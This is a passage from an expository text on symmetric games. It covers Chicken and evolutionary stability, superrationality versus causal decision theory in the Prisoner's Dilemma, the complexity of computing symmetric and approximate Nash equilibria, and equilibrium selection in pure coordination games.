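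The conflict of interest helps here because it gives both players a reason to prefer the egalitarian convention. If both events were equally good, the two conventions would give the same payoffs, and the players would find it as hard to choose between conventions as between events.

### One population or two

The symmetric equilibrium of Chicken also has a different status depending on whether the players come from one population or two. Suppose first that everyone belongs to the same population, and that members meet at random without any cue to tell them apart. If a fraction p of them swerve, going straight pays

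10p − 9

more than swerving. When more than 90% swerve, going straight is better, so its share should grow. When fewer than 90% swerve, swerving is better and its share should grow. Either way the population moves back towards 90%.

This equilibrium is also evolutionarily stable, in the biologists' sense. A strategy y is evolutionarily stable if every other strategy x either does worse than y against y, or does equally well against y but worse than y against x. In Chicken, every strategy does equally well against the 90% mixture, so we only need to check that the mixture does better against x than x does against itself. If x swerves with probability p, the mixture does better by 10(0.9 − p)², which is positive unless x is the mixture itself.

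Now suppose that row players and column players come from separate populations, such as cars from the north and cars from the south on a one-lane bridge. Let p be the fraction of northern drivers who swerve and q the fraction of southern drivers who do. The payoff from going straight minus the payoff from swerving is 10q − 9 for a northern driver and 10p − 9 for a southern driver. At p = 0.91 and q = 0.89, northern drivers do better by swerving and southern drivers do better by going straight. As they adjust, p rises and q falls, which widens the difference until all northern drivers swerve and all southern drivers go straight. A small difference in the other direction leads to the opposite equilibrium. The populations return to 90% only if their adjustments stay exactly balanced.

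Milchtaich (2020), in *Static Stability in Games*, obtains a similar contrast from a single definition of stability based only on the players' incentives. In a symmetric two-player game, where stability is a property of a strategy, his definition is equivalent to evolutionary stability. In an asymmetric game, where it is a property of a pair of strategies, only strict equilibria are stable, those in which each player would lose by any change of strategy. The best-response condition implies that a mixed equilibrium is never strict. Selten had already shown in 1980, for animal contests, that an evolutionarily stable strategy must be pure if opponents always have different roles.

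Milchtaich's result does not determine how a population will move, since that depends on how its members adjust. His definition also assumes that the sizes of different players' gains are comparable. But in Chicken, play leaves the mixed equilibrium, as predicted, under any gradual adjustment in which the action with the higher payoff spreads in each population, except in the exactly balanced case.

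The condition B = Aᵀ does not determine which of these cases applies, because the matrices are the same for both. With one population and no roles, occasional crashes continue indefinitely and everyone's expected payoff is −0.1. With two populations there are no crashes, but one group always gets 1 and the other always gets −1. Owners and intruders avoid both the crashes and the lasting inequality if each animal is sometimes an owner and sometimes an intruder. The distinction matters less for coordination games like Hi-Lo, where the mixed equilibrium is unstable with either one population or two.

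### The argument that alike players should cooperate

So far, each player has treated the other's strategy as fixed. Some authors have argued that two rational players in a symmetric game should not do this, because whatever one of them concludes, the other will conclude too. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the argument to a 1966 book by Anatol Rapoport, who did not press it strongly. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter made it well known in a 1983 magazine column, reprinted in Hofstadter (1985), *Metamagical Themas*. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the argument runs as follows:

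1. Both players are rational, and this is common knowledge.
2. The game is symmetric and the players have the same information, so they face the same problem.
3. Reasoning alone determines what a rational player should do, and it gives a single answer.
4. Therefore both players will make the same choice, and neither can exploit the other.
5. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1.
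6. Therefore a rational player should cooperate.

Hofstadter compares the players to two schoolchildren in different counties who each divide 507 by 13. Both will get 39 if they divide correctly, though neither influences the other. He calls players who take this into account "superrational".

Superrational players may also randomise. If both cooperate with probability p, each expects

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²,

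which is highest at p = 1. With other payoffs the same reasoning can favour occasional defection. If exploiting a cooperator paid 7 instead of 5, the players would do best to cooperate with probability 5/6, because each would sometimes gain from being the only defector. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls such games impure.

In the symmetric equilibrium of Nash's theorem, xᵀAx ≥ x̂ᵀAx for every x̂, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. A superrational player instead chooses x to maximise xᵀAx, as if both players would change together. In Chicken, superrational players therefore both swerve, as *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) also finds. Each then gets 0 instead of the −0.1 from the symmetric equilibrium, but either could gain 1 by going straight while the other swerves.

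The argument is less attractive when players need to act differently. In one of Hofstadter's puzzles, a trillionaire writes to twenty people and offers a billion dollars to the one who replies, provided that exactly one does. If all twenty reach the same definite decision, nobody wins. If they reason alike, the best they can do is each reply with probability 1/20, which produces exactly one reply about 38% of the time. An example in *Superrational types* (2018) shows that when two players cannot randomise, both can do worse by choosing the same action than by choosing different ones.

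Step 4 also depends on how the actions are named. In Battle of the Sexes, two players meet if they both choose "the first event", but not if they both choose "my favourite".

### Does a like-minded player's choice depend on mine?

Steps 1 to 4 do not favour cooperation over defection. If the correct answer is to defect, both players will defect, which is also a symmetric outcome. The disputed step is the last one, where a player compares the two symmetric outcomes as though choosing between them. Symmetry may rule out outcomes where one player cooperates and the other defects, but that does not mean one player's cooperation would cause the other's.

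The philosopher David Lewis pressed this objection in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). He considers two prisoners who can each take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if the other declines the thousand. A prisoner's own choice has no causal effect on whether he gets the million, so taking the thousand leaves him a thousand dollars better off than declining it would have. Lewis holds that taking it is the rational choice "no matter how much alike the two partners may be".

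The two sides calculate expected payoffs differently. Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks the other will make the same choice with probability r. If the player treats their own choice as evidence about the other's, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r. Cooperating is better when r exceeds 5/7, so the players need not be exact copies. In Lewis's example, r only has to exceed 0.5005. A causal decision theorist instead gives the other player's cooperation a probability s that stays the same whatever one does. Cooperating is then worth 3s and defecting is worth 5s + (1 − s) = 1 + 4s, so defecting is always better.

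Hofstadter denies that his argument needs any strange causation. Suppose the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes on the table. A schoolchild who corrects their answer from 49 to 39 does not change the answers in the other envelopes, but now has reason to expect different ones. Likewise, if one rational player concludes by logic that they should defect, the others have already reached the same conclusion for the same reason. This explains how one choice can be evidence about another, which Lewis accepts, but it does not answer Lewis's claim that a player should ignore such evidence when deciding what to do.

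Hofstadter also tried the game on twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice that applied against all nineteen others. Universal cooperation would have paid each of them $57 and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated received $15 each. One friend guessed that the others would think as he did and estimated from his own inclinations that about a third would cooperate. He then treated that number as fixed and defected. The result suggests that intelligent people with the same information cannot count on each other to reason in the same way. It does not refute the argument, which applies only to players who accept it and know that the others do.

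The reply to Lewis is stronger when the players are exact copies. If two players are physically identical and in identical surroundings, and nothing random affects them, they cannot choose differently. The case for defecting compares each outcome with one in which only one player's choice changes, which is impossible here. Leslie (1991) imagines a universe whose two halves match exactly. If he threw a stone, his double would throw one too. Leslie says that he "quasi-causes" the double's throw, which is not true causation but ensures the throw just as well.

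Lewis was aware of such cases and still recommended defection. He and Leslie disagree about what would have happened if a player who defected had cooperated. On Lewis's view, the other player's choice would not have changed, because nothing the first player does can affect it. On Leslie's view, the double would also have cooperated, because otherwise it would not be a double. The payoff matrix cannot settle this, since it lists the payoffs for each pair of choices but not which pairs are possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each side still has committed defenders.

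Howard avoids the dispute by changing the game. In his imaginary tournament, people submit programs, and each program can read its opponent's text before choosing. One program, MIRROR, cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Howard shows how to write such a program without an infinite regress. Each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In a tournament with five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, each MIRROR scores 13 and each defector scores 9.

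Lewis's objection does not apply to someone deciding whether to submit MIRROR, because that decision causes all the copies to cooperate with one another. An opponent cannot exploit MIRROR either, because it defects against any program whose text differs from its own. But this protection makes cooperation fragile, since two versions of MIRROR that differ only by an extra space would defect against each other even though their reasoning is the same.

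## Whether symmetry makes equilibria easier to compute

Symmetry alone does not make exact equilibria easy to find. Computer scientists usually count a task as easy if some algorithm completes it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. A symmetric equilibrium is a single strategy that is a best response to itself, so an algorithm has to work out only half as many probabilities as for an ordinary equilibrium, but this reduction does not make the task easy by that standard. Symmetry has helped researchers find good approximate equilibria, but other features of the payoffs matter more.

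### The Lemke-Howson path

In the earlier 3 × 2 game, the Lemke-Howson algorithm waived the equilibrium condition for one action and then followed a path to an equilibrium. At each corner between the start and the end of the path, exactly one action is both unplayed and a best response, and von Stengel shows that this action determines the next step. If the action has just become a best response, its owner starts playing it. If its owner has just stopped playing it, the other player changes strategy so that it is no longer a best response.

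This is why the path never branches and must end at an equilibrium. The path reaches any pure equilibrium in two steps if one starts by waiving the condition for an action that the equilibrium uses. In the 3 × 2 game, waiving it for row 1 leads to row 1 and then to its best response, left. Row 1 is also the best response to left, so the path ends there. Other equilibria may be unreachable. Robert Wilson found a 3 × 3 game with three equilibria in which the path leads to the same one whichever action is waived at the start.

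Each step takes little calculation, but the path can be very long. The number of corners grows exponentially with the number of actions, and the argument that the path must end does not limit how many it visits.

### The class PPAD

In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, a class of problems that captures searches of this kind. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) describes its basic problem, which involves a network of points joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow in and at most one out. Given a point with an arrow out but none in, we have to find another end of a path. One must exist, because the network is finite and the path from the known point cannot loop back. The network is exponentially large, and we have only a quick rule for finding a point's neighbours, so following the arrows would work but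 could take exponentially long.

PPAD contains every problem that one can translate into this one in polynomial time. Finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game is such a problem, since the corners of the Lemke-Howson paths are the points and the artificial starting point is the known end. In papers published between 2006 and 2009, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that one can also translate every problem in PPAD into finding an equilibrium of a game, as did Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng, whose result covers games with only two players. Finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game is therefore PPAD-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD.

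Nobody has found such an algorithm. Ghosh and Hollender (2024) point out in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* that several assumptions from cryptography imply that none exists. They also explain why researchers needed a new complexity class. The theory of NP-completeness deals with problems that may have no solution, whereas every game has an equilibrium, and checking one is easy. A problem with both properties cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers doubt.

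Asking for a particular kind of equilibrium can make the search harder. Kontogiannis and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium of index +1 in a nondegenerate game is complete for PPADS, a class that contains PPAD and is probably larger. In Hi-Lo, both pure equilibria have index +1 and the mixed one has index −1. In the network, an equilibrium of index +1 is the end of a path, so the start of another path no longer counts as a solution.

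### Turning any game into a symmetric one

Equilibria are no easier to compute in symmetric games than in the general bimatrix games these results cover, because every bimatrix game can be embedded in a symmetric one.

Suppose all the payoffs in an m × n game (A, B) are positive. If they are not, adding a constant to every entry makes them so without changing any best response. In the new game, each player may choose any row or any column of the original. If one chooses a row and the other a column, they get what the original row player and column player would get. If both choose rows or both choose columns, they get 0. With rows listed before columns, each player's own payoffs are

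M = [0 A; Bᵀ 0],

where the entries are blocks of numbers. The new game is (M, Mᵀ), which is symmetric.

Let z be the strategy that both players use in a symmetric equilibrium of this game, and let r and c be the parts of z on the original rows and columns. Against z, the payoffs of the rows are the entries of Ac and the payoffs of the columns are the entries of Bᵀr.

Neither part can be empty. If z used only rows, two players following it would always get 0. But either could switch to a column and get a weighted average of entries of B, which are all positive, so z would not be a best response to itself. If z used only columns, either player could gain by switching to a row.

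Let s be the total probability of the rows in z. Since 0 < s < 1, the vectors x = r/s and y = c/(1 − s) are mixed strategies in the original game. By the best-response condition, every row with positive probability in z has a payoff at least as high as that of any other row. The row payoffs are Ac = (1 − s)Ay, so the rows in x are best responses to y. Similarly, the column payoffs are Bᵀr = sBᵀx, so the columns in y are best responses to x. Therefore (x, y) is an equilibrium of (A, B).

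The rows and columns that z uses must also give the same payoff. If the original players get u and v at (x, y), this means (1 − s)u = sv, so s = u/(u + v). Each equilibrium of the original game therefore corresponds to exactly one symmetric equilibrium of the new one. For example, if we add 1 to every payoff in Battle of the Sexes, meeting at the first event gives the row player 3 and the column player 2, so s = 3/5. In the corresponding symmetric equilibrium, each player chooses the first event's row with probability 3/5 and its column with probability 2/5.

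David Gale, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker used this kind of construction, called symmetrization, for zero-sum games in 1950. Griesmer, Hoffman and Robinson studied the bimatrix case in 1963. Together with the later results on PPAD, symmetrization shows that finding a symmetric equilibrium is as hard as finding an equilibrium of any bimatrix game.

Finding a symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric game (A, Aᵀ) is also no harder than finding an equilibrium of a general bimatrix game, because of what Andrew McLennan and Rabee Tourky called imitation games. In the imitation game for A, the row player keeps the matrix A, and the column player gets a payoff of 1 for choosing the action with the same number as the row player's and 0 otherwise. In an equilibrium (x, y) of this game, the column player uses only the actions that x makes most likely. Those actions are in the support of x, so they are best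 responses to y. The strategy y is therefore a best response to itself, and (y, y) is an equilibrium of (A, Aᵀ).

### Symmetric games and asymmetric equilibria

Computing an equilibrium of a symmetric game remains difficult even if asymmetric equilibria are accepted. Suppose the two players of (M, Mᵀ) are in equilibrium with different strategies. One player's rows and the other's columns form an equilibrium of (A, B) if both parts are non-empty. Because the payoffs are positive, both parts are non-empty in at least one of the two possible pairings. Any equilibrium of (M, Mᵀ) therefore yields an equilibrium of (A, B).

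Finding an asymmetric equilibrium can be harder still. Some symmetric games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, don't have one. Mehta, Vazirani and Yazdanbod (2014), in *Settling Some Open Problems on 2-Player Symmetric Nash Equilibria*, proved that deciding whether a symmetric game has an asymmetric equilibrium is NP-complete. They convert a bimatrix game into a symmetric game that has an asymmetric equilibrium exactly when the original has at least two equilibria. Other researchers had already shown that deciding whether a game has at least two equilibria is NP-complete.

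In some games, however, a symmetric equilibrium is harder to find than an asymmetric one. Tewolde and colleagues take a symmetric game with payoffs between 0 and 1 and add one action. The new action has a payoff of −10 against itself and 2 against any old action, and each old action has a payoff of 2 against it. The new game has an obvious equilibrium in which one player uses the new action, the other uses any old one, and both get 2. In a symmetric equilibrium, each player uses the new action with a probability between 1/13 and 1/7. The rest of the time, both must play a symmetric equilibrium of the original game, which is as hard to find as before.

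### Approximate equilibria

Since exact equilibria are hard to find, researchers have looked for pairs of strategies from which neither player can gain much by switching. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a pair of strategies is an ε-approximate equilibrium if neither player's regret exceeds ε. With ε = 0.1, for instance, neither player can gain more than a tenth of the payoff range by switching.

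In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed that every game with n actions per player has an ε-approximate equilibrium in which each player uses about (log n)/ε² actions. An algorithm can therefore find one by trying all supports of that size. For a fixed ε, the number of steps is roughly n raised to a multiple of log n, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

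Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, for some small constant ε, no algorithm can do much better, assuming that problems in PPAD can require exponential time. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can reach that ε. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extand the bound to an ε that shrinks as games grow, assuming a further conjecture about PPAD. The result, which Golowich produced with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, implies that the factor 1/ε² in the exponent is also essentially unavoidable.

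Rubinstein's theorem does not identify the smallest ε that polynomial-time algorithms can reach. A simple one from 2006, by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, achieves 1/2:

1. Pick any row i.
2. Find a column j that is a best response to row i.
3. Find a row k that is a best response to column j.
4. Let the row player choose i or k with probability 1/2 each, and let the column player choose j.

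The row player chooses k, a best response to j, half the time, so the row player's regret is at most 1/2. The column player has no regret when the row player chooses i and at most 1 when the row player chooses k, so the column player's average regret is also at most 1/2. In Matching Pennies, with payoffs rescaled to 0 and 1, the row player's regret is exactly 1/2.

Further work lowered the guarantee to 0.382 in 2007 and then to 0.364. In 2008 Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis reached 0.3393. Their algorithm adjusts both strategies to reduce the larger of the two regrets until no small change helps, then combines the resulting strategies. About fifteen years later, Argyrios Deligkas, Michail Fasoulakis and Markakis refined this method to reach 1/3. The last two guarantees, like some of those below, allow an extra error δ that can be as small as one likes.

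For symmetric games, Spyros Kontogiannis and Spirakis had already reached an approximation of 1/3 in 2011. Under a stricter definition, in which every action a player uses must be within ε of the best response, researchers reached 1/2 for symmetric games in 2014 and for all bimatrix games in 2023. Symmetry has therefore made approximation easier to analyse, even though it leaves the exact problem in the same complexity class.

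### Below one third

Two papers in October 2026 achieved approximation guarantees well below 1/3. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) achieves about 0.30954 for all bimatrix games. Li and Li used OpenAI's Codex to propose and refine candidate algorithms and to develop the proof of the guarantee. Their work began with correspondence about Davit Gondauri's preprint, which reports an improvement on 1/3 of only 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

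Li and Li's algorithm begins with the adjustment process of Tsaknakis and Spirakis. It then repeatedly fixes one player's strategy and solves a linear program to find the other's, minimizing the larger of the two players' regrets. Another step mixes each player's earlier strategies, and the algorithm returns the best of five candidate pairs. Li and Li prove the guarantee by showing that at least one of the five pairs has a regret no higher than the bound.

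*Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium of a symmetric game with an approximation guarantee of 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.2929. The algorithm returns one strategy p for both players to use, so it has to control only one regret, which is the largest entry of Ap minus pᵀAp, where A is the row player's payoff matrix. It solves a series of zero-sum games, each of which takes polynomial time.

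In the first of these games, one player picks a pair of actions (i, j), the other picks an action k, and the first player receives a_ik − a_kj from the second. If the second player uses a mixed strategy x, the most the first can get is

max_i (Ax)_i − min_j (xᵀA)_j.

The regret of x is at most this quantity, because xᵀAx is at least the lowest payoff that x gets against any single action. So if the value v of the zero-sum game is at most ε, the original game has an ε-approximate equilibrium in which both players use the second player's optimal strategy from the zero-sum game.

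If v is greater than ε, the algorithm uses the first player's optimal strategy instead. Let a be the distribution of i under this strategy and b the distribution of j. Since the strategy guarantees v against every k,

(aᵀA)_k − (Ab)_k ≥ v.

Payoffs are nonnegative, so a earns at least v against every action. Averaging the inequality over k with the probabilities in a gives aᵀAa ≥ aᵀAb + v, and averaging with those in b gives aᵀAb ≥ bᵀAb + v. Together they give aᵀAa ≥ 2v. No action can earn more than 1, so the regret of a is at most 1 − 2v, which is less than 1 − 2ε. Setting ε = 1/3 makes the bounds in the two cases equal and gives the old guarantee.

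To get below 1/3, Jaillet and Farina repair the strategy a. They collect the actions that are best or nearly best responses to it and solve a zero-sum game with A as its matrix, in which both players may use only those actions. If its value is at least 1 − ε, the row player's optimal strategy earns at least 1 − ε against itself. Since no action can earn more than 1, this strategy's regret is at most ε and the algorithm can stop. Otherwise, there is a strategy z against which none of those actions earns more than 1 − ε. The algorithm mixes a small amount α of z into the current strategy:

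p′ = (1 − α)a + αz.

This makes the most tempting deviations less attractive. The other actions may do well against z, but they were far enough behind to begin with. The payoff from both players using p′ also stays fairly high, since z uses only near-best responses to a and a earns at least ε against anything. The new regret is at most

1 − α + α² − 2ε(1 − α).

Setting this equal to ε gives ε = (1 − α + α²)/(3 − 2α), which has a minimum of about 0.3229 at α ≈ 0.177, so this is the guarantee after one repair. The repaired strategy still earns at least (1 − α)ε against every action, so the algorithm can repeat the repair. Thirteen repairs with weights falling from 1/14 to 1/26 give 0.3, and more repairs bring the guarantee arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/√2.

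Jaillet and Farina present their result as the first unconditional polynomial-time guarantee below 1/3 for symmetric games. Taken literally, this claim is too broad, because every symmetric game is a bimatrix game and so is covered by Li and Li's slightly earlier result, which Jaillet and Farina do not mention. They also claim, more narrowly, to be the first to compute a *symmetric* approximate equilibrium below 1/3 in every symmetric game. This claim is better supported, since Li and Li's algorithm treats the two players alike but does not guarantee that they end up with the same strategy. Jaillet and Farina's guarantee of 0.2929 is also the lower of the two, and neither figure appears to have been improved by early December 2026.

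Symmetrization does not extend the better guarantee to all bimatrix games. If z has regret ε in the symmetrized game, the argument above bounds the original players' regrets only by ε/(s(1 − s)), which is at least 4ε because s(1 − s) is at most 1/4. For ε = 0.2929 this bound exceeds 1, so it places no restriction on the regrets. An exact equilibrium has ε = 0, so it still gives an exact equilibrium of the original game.

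### Payoff structures that make a difference

For exact equilibria, the relation between the two players' payoffs matters more than symmetry. The following table compares three kinds of symmetric game.

| Symmetric game | Finding any equilibrium | Finding a symmetric equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| No further restriction | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Zero-sum | polynomial time | polynomial time |
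| Common-payoff | polynomial time | CLS-complete |

The value of a symmetric zero-sum game is 0, so a symmetric equilibrium is any strategy x for which no entry of Ax is positive. These conditions are linear inequalities, which linear programming solves in polynomial time. Tewolde and colleagues show that in any two-player zero-sum game one can find an equilibrium that respects all of Nash's symmetries without first working out what they are. This is possible because the equilibria form a convex set, which every symmetry maps to itself. Exactly one equilibrium has the smallest sum of squared probabilities, so every symmetry must leave it unchanged.

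Games that are close to zero-sum can be easy too. In a zero-sum game, every entry of A + B is 0. In a game of rank 1, each entry of A + B is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Bharat Adsul and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for these games in 2011, but the algorithm may return an asymmetric equilibrium when the game is symmetric. Mehta and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm that always returns a symmetric equilibrium, but finding one is PPAD-complete for symmetric games of rank 6 or more.

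In a common-payoff game, the largest entry of the matrix is a pure equilibrium, since neither player can get a higher payoff. This equilibrium may not be symmetric. If A = B = [0 1; 1 0], for example, both players get 1 when they choose different actions, but in the only symmetric equilibrium each player chooses either action with equal probability and gets 1/2 on average.

Symmetric equilibria of these games have a simple description in terms of xᵀAx, the payoff when both players use x. Suppose both players move a small probability δ from action j to action i. Because A = Aᵀ, the payoff xᵀAx changes by approximately

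2δ((Ax)_i − (Ax)_j).

To this approximation, no such move raises the payoff if and only if every action in use has the largest entry of Ax. This is the best-response condition, so the symmetric equilibria are the stationary points of xᵀAx, meaning the points where no small change gives a first-order gain. In Hi-Lo, if both players choose high with probability p, the payoff is 2p² + (1 − p)². It has local maxima at p = 0 and p = 1 and a minimum at p = 1/3, and these are the game's three equilibria.

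The description fails if the players' payoffs differ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, xᵀAx is highest when both players cooperate. Superrational players would therefore cooperate, but mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. In a symmetric common-payoff game, the strategy that superrational players would choose is always an equilibrium.

Gradient ascent searches for stationary points by repeatedly moving in the direction in which the payoff rises fastest. The class CLS (continuous local search) covers problems of this kind. John Fearnley and colleagues proved that CLS consists of the problems in both PPAD and PLS, a class of searches that improve a solution step by step until no neighbouring solution is better. Ghosh and Hollender proved that finding a symmetric equilibrium of a common-payoff game is CLS-complete. This problem is therefore probably easier than finding an equilibrium of a general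 bimatrix game, but probably still can't be solved in polynomial time.

In a common-payoff game, the difficulty arises only at very high accuracy. If the permitted error shrinks no faster than one over some power of the size of the game, gradient ascent finds an equilibrium to within that error in polynomial time. In a general bimatrix game, the problem can be PPAD-complete even with that much error allowed.

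Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game with common payoffs is hard only when both players must use the same strategy, but with many players it can be hard without that requirement. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) studies networks in which each player chooses one action to use with all their neighbours, and both players in each neighbouring pair receive the same payoff from their two choices. Finding any equilibrium, pure or mixed, is CLS-complete even if each player has only two actions. Searching the payoff table for its largest entry is no longer practical, because the table has 2^N cells for N players.

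## Pure coordination: shared interests without a way to choose

In a pure coordination game, both players always receive the same payoff. They gain only if they choose matching actions, and every match gives the same payoff. If each player has n actions and a match gives each of them 1, both payoff matrices are the n × n identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else.

Three of the other example games each lack one part of this definition. In Hi-Lo, one match has a higher payoff than the other, so the players have a reason to prefer it. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter gets 3 from a hare whatever the other hunter does, so trying for the better match is risky. In Battle of the Sexes, the players disagree about which match is better. Pure coordination has none of these features, so the only difficulty is settling on the same one of several equally good equilibria.

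Authors use the term "coordination game" in different ways. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, use "pure coordination" much as above. Honda calls a game a coordination game if every way of matching is a strict equilibrium, which includes the Stag Hunt. His "pure coordination games" may have unequal prizes, so they include Hi-Lo and, once he extends the definition to asymmetric games, Battle of the Sexes. In *Pure-Strategy Equilibrium for Bi-matrix Games and Coordination Games*, Lahiri (2025) requires a symmetric game with at least two pure equilibria, and the set of pure equilibria must not change when both players receive the average of their two payoffs. Battle of the Sexes meets this definition once its strategies are renamed, but Chicken does not, because averaging the payoffs makes mutual swerving an equilibrium too.

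### The equilibria and what they pay

The 2^n − 1 equilibria described earlier, in which both players choose uniformly from the same set of actions, are the only ones. Suppose (x, y) is an equilibrium. Row i has expected payoff y_i against y, so the row player uses only the actions that are most likely under y. Those actions have positive probability in y, so the support of x lies inside the support of y. By the same argument, the column player uses only the actions that are most likely under x, so the support of y lies inside the support of x. The two supports are therefore the same, and every action in them has the highest probability under both x and y, so both strategies are uniform on that support.

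In an equilibrium where both players mix over the same k actions, each expects 1/k of the prize. With ten actions, each player expects the full prize in ten equilibria, half of it in 45, and a tenth in the one that uses every action.

Patek, Beling and Zhao (2007), in *Natural Solutions for a Class of Symmetric Games*, give formulas for more players and for unequal prizes. If N players must all choose the same action, mixing over k equal options gives an expected payoff of 1/k^(N−1) of the prize. For example, five friends who each toss a coin to choose between two cafés will all meet one time in 16. When two players face unequal prizes, they play each action in the chosen set with probability proportional to the reciprocal of its prize, and the expected payoff is 1 divided by the sum of those reciprocals. In Hi-Lo this gives 1/(1/2 + 1) = 2/3, as before. Adding an action to the set always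 lowers the payoff, so the players would rather use a single action, but when the prizes are equal, they have n equally good ones to choose from.

### The symmetry argument

According to a well-known argument, players in a pure coordination game can do no better than chance. It has three premises:

1. Nothing available to both players distinguishes one action from another.
2. A rule for playing the game can treat two actions differently only if something distinguishes them.
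3. The players choose independently, without a shared signal.

Given the first two premises, each player's rule must assign probability 1/n to every action. Since the players choose independently, they match with probability 1/n. The argument therefore allows only the equilibrium with the lowest payoff.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten imposed a similar requirement in their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection. Under this requirement, which Bhaskar calls symmetry invariance, the selected equilibrium must stay the same when the players or strategies are relabelled. Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory that would select one equilibrium in every game from its mathematical structure alone. Such a theory gives no grounds for selecting the first meeting place over the second.

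Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, instead derived the restriction from the players' situation. Goyal and Janssen explain that a pair of strategies is "attainable" in Haller and Crawford's sense only if each player treats undistinguished actions alike and players in undistinguished positions use the same strategy. This condition is appropriate when the players have no common labelling, so each can tell their own actions apart but does not know which of the other's actions match them.

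Suppose two people in separate rooms each have a row of n buttons. Hidden wires connect each button in one room to one in the other, and the players win if they press a connected pair. If every wiring is equally likely, a player who always presses the leftmost button wins with probability 1/n, whatever the other player does. Because the players don't know the wiring, they can't do better than chance, even if neither of them randomises.

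### The objection that real actions have names

The first premise is arguably rarely true, since real options nearly always have names, positions or histories. It matters a great deal because, as Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021) note in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, a rule that could use names could guarantee that two players following it match in a single round, simply by naming a winning pair. Haller and Crawford likewise assume that players with a common labelling choose an optimal pair of strategies and match immediately.

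Goyal and Janssen do not accept that last step. Even with a common labelling, there are n optimal pairs, and the players may have different ones in mind. They can use the labels to describe the plan "both go to the first place", but they can describe "both go to the second place" just as well. For example, two people who meet on a pavement both know left from right but may still keep stepping into each other's way.

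The objection does show that the argument is conditional. If a name makes one option stand out to both players, they can do much better than chance. But if the names only tell the options apart, the players still have to choose between equally good plans. An experimenter can also make the first premise true by removing the names and showing each player the options in a different random order.

### When the lower prize is the better choice

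If the players cannot tell the best options apart, they may do better with an option with a lower prize. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, two players each pick yellow, blue, green or red. Each gets 12 if they match on yellow, blue or green, 10 if they match on red, and 0 if they do not match.

Exchanging any of the three 12-point colours leaves the payoffs unchanged, so players bound by this symmetry must give those colours equal probabilities. Red has a different prize, so they may treat it differently. If each picks red with probability r and each other colour with probability (1 − r)/3, each expects

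10r² + 3 × 12 × ((1 − r)/3)² = 10r² + 4(1 − r)².

The players get 10 if they always pick red and an average of 4 if they mix evenly over the other three colours. Their expected payoff is lowest, at about 2.9, in the equilibrium that uses all four colours, where each picks red with probability r = 2/7. In effect, they face a Hi-Lo game in which red is worth 10 and "one of the others" is worth 4, so red is the better choice, and would be even if its prize were 5. Researchers had already used this reasoning in other-play, a method for training AI agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

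Patek and colleagues had made a similar argument for prizes of 3, 6, 6 and 6. The first option pays 3, while mixing equally over the other three pays 2 on average. They call the equilibrium they select the "natural solution", the best that players can achieve "without any player having to guess how to do so".

The definition given by Patek and colleagues is sometimes stricter than symmetry requires. Suppose two options are worth 4, three are worth 6 and four are worth 8. Mixing over any one of these groups gives an expected payoff of 2. Patek and colleagues conclude that the players cannot choose between the groups and must mix over all nine options, which gives only 2/3. But the groups have different prizes, so the rule "mix over the options with the highest prize" respects every symmetry of the game. The stricter requirement makes sense only if the players might break the tie in different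 ways, for example if one looks for the highest prize and the other for the smallest group.

### Prizes that are nearly equal

Suppose the three prizes of 12 become 11.9, 12 and 12.1. No two colours are interchangeable any more, and matching on the 12.1 colour is better than any other outcome. The natural solution therefore switches from red to that colour, and would do so however small the difference was. Patek and colleagues acknowledge that their concept is extremely sensitive to small changes in payoffs.

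The economist Eric van Damme considered such cases in *Equilibrium selection in team games* (1996). Tewolde and colleagues report his argument that even the slightest uncertainty about the payoffs, whether from random variation or private information, may be reason enough for both players to pick red.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that each of the three colours is equally likely to be the one worth 12.1. Each player independently identifies it correctly with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. If both go for the colour they think is best, they match with probability

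0.9² + 2 × 0.05² = 0.815,

and each expects about 9.86, slightly less than the 10 they would get from red.

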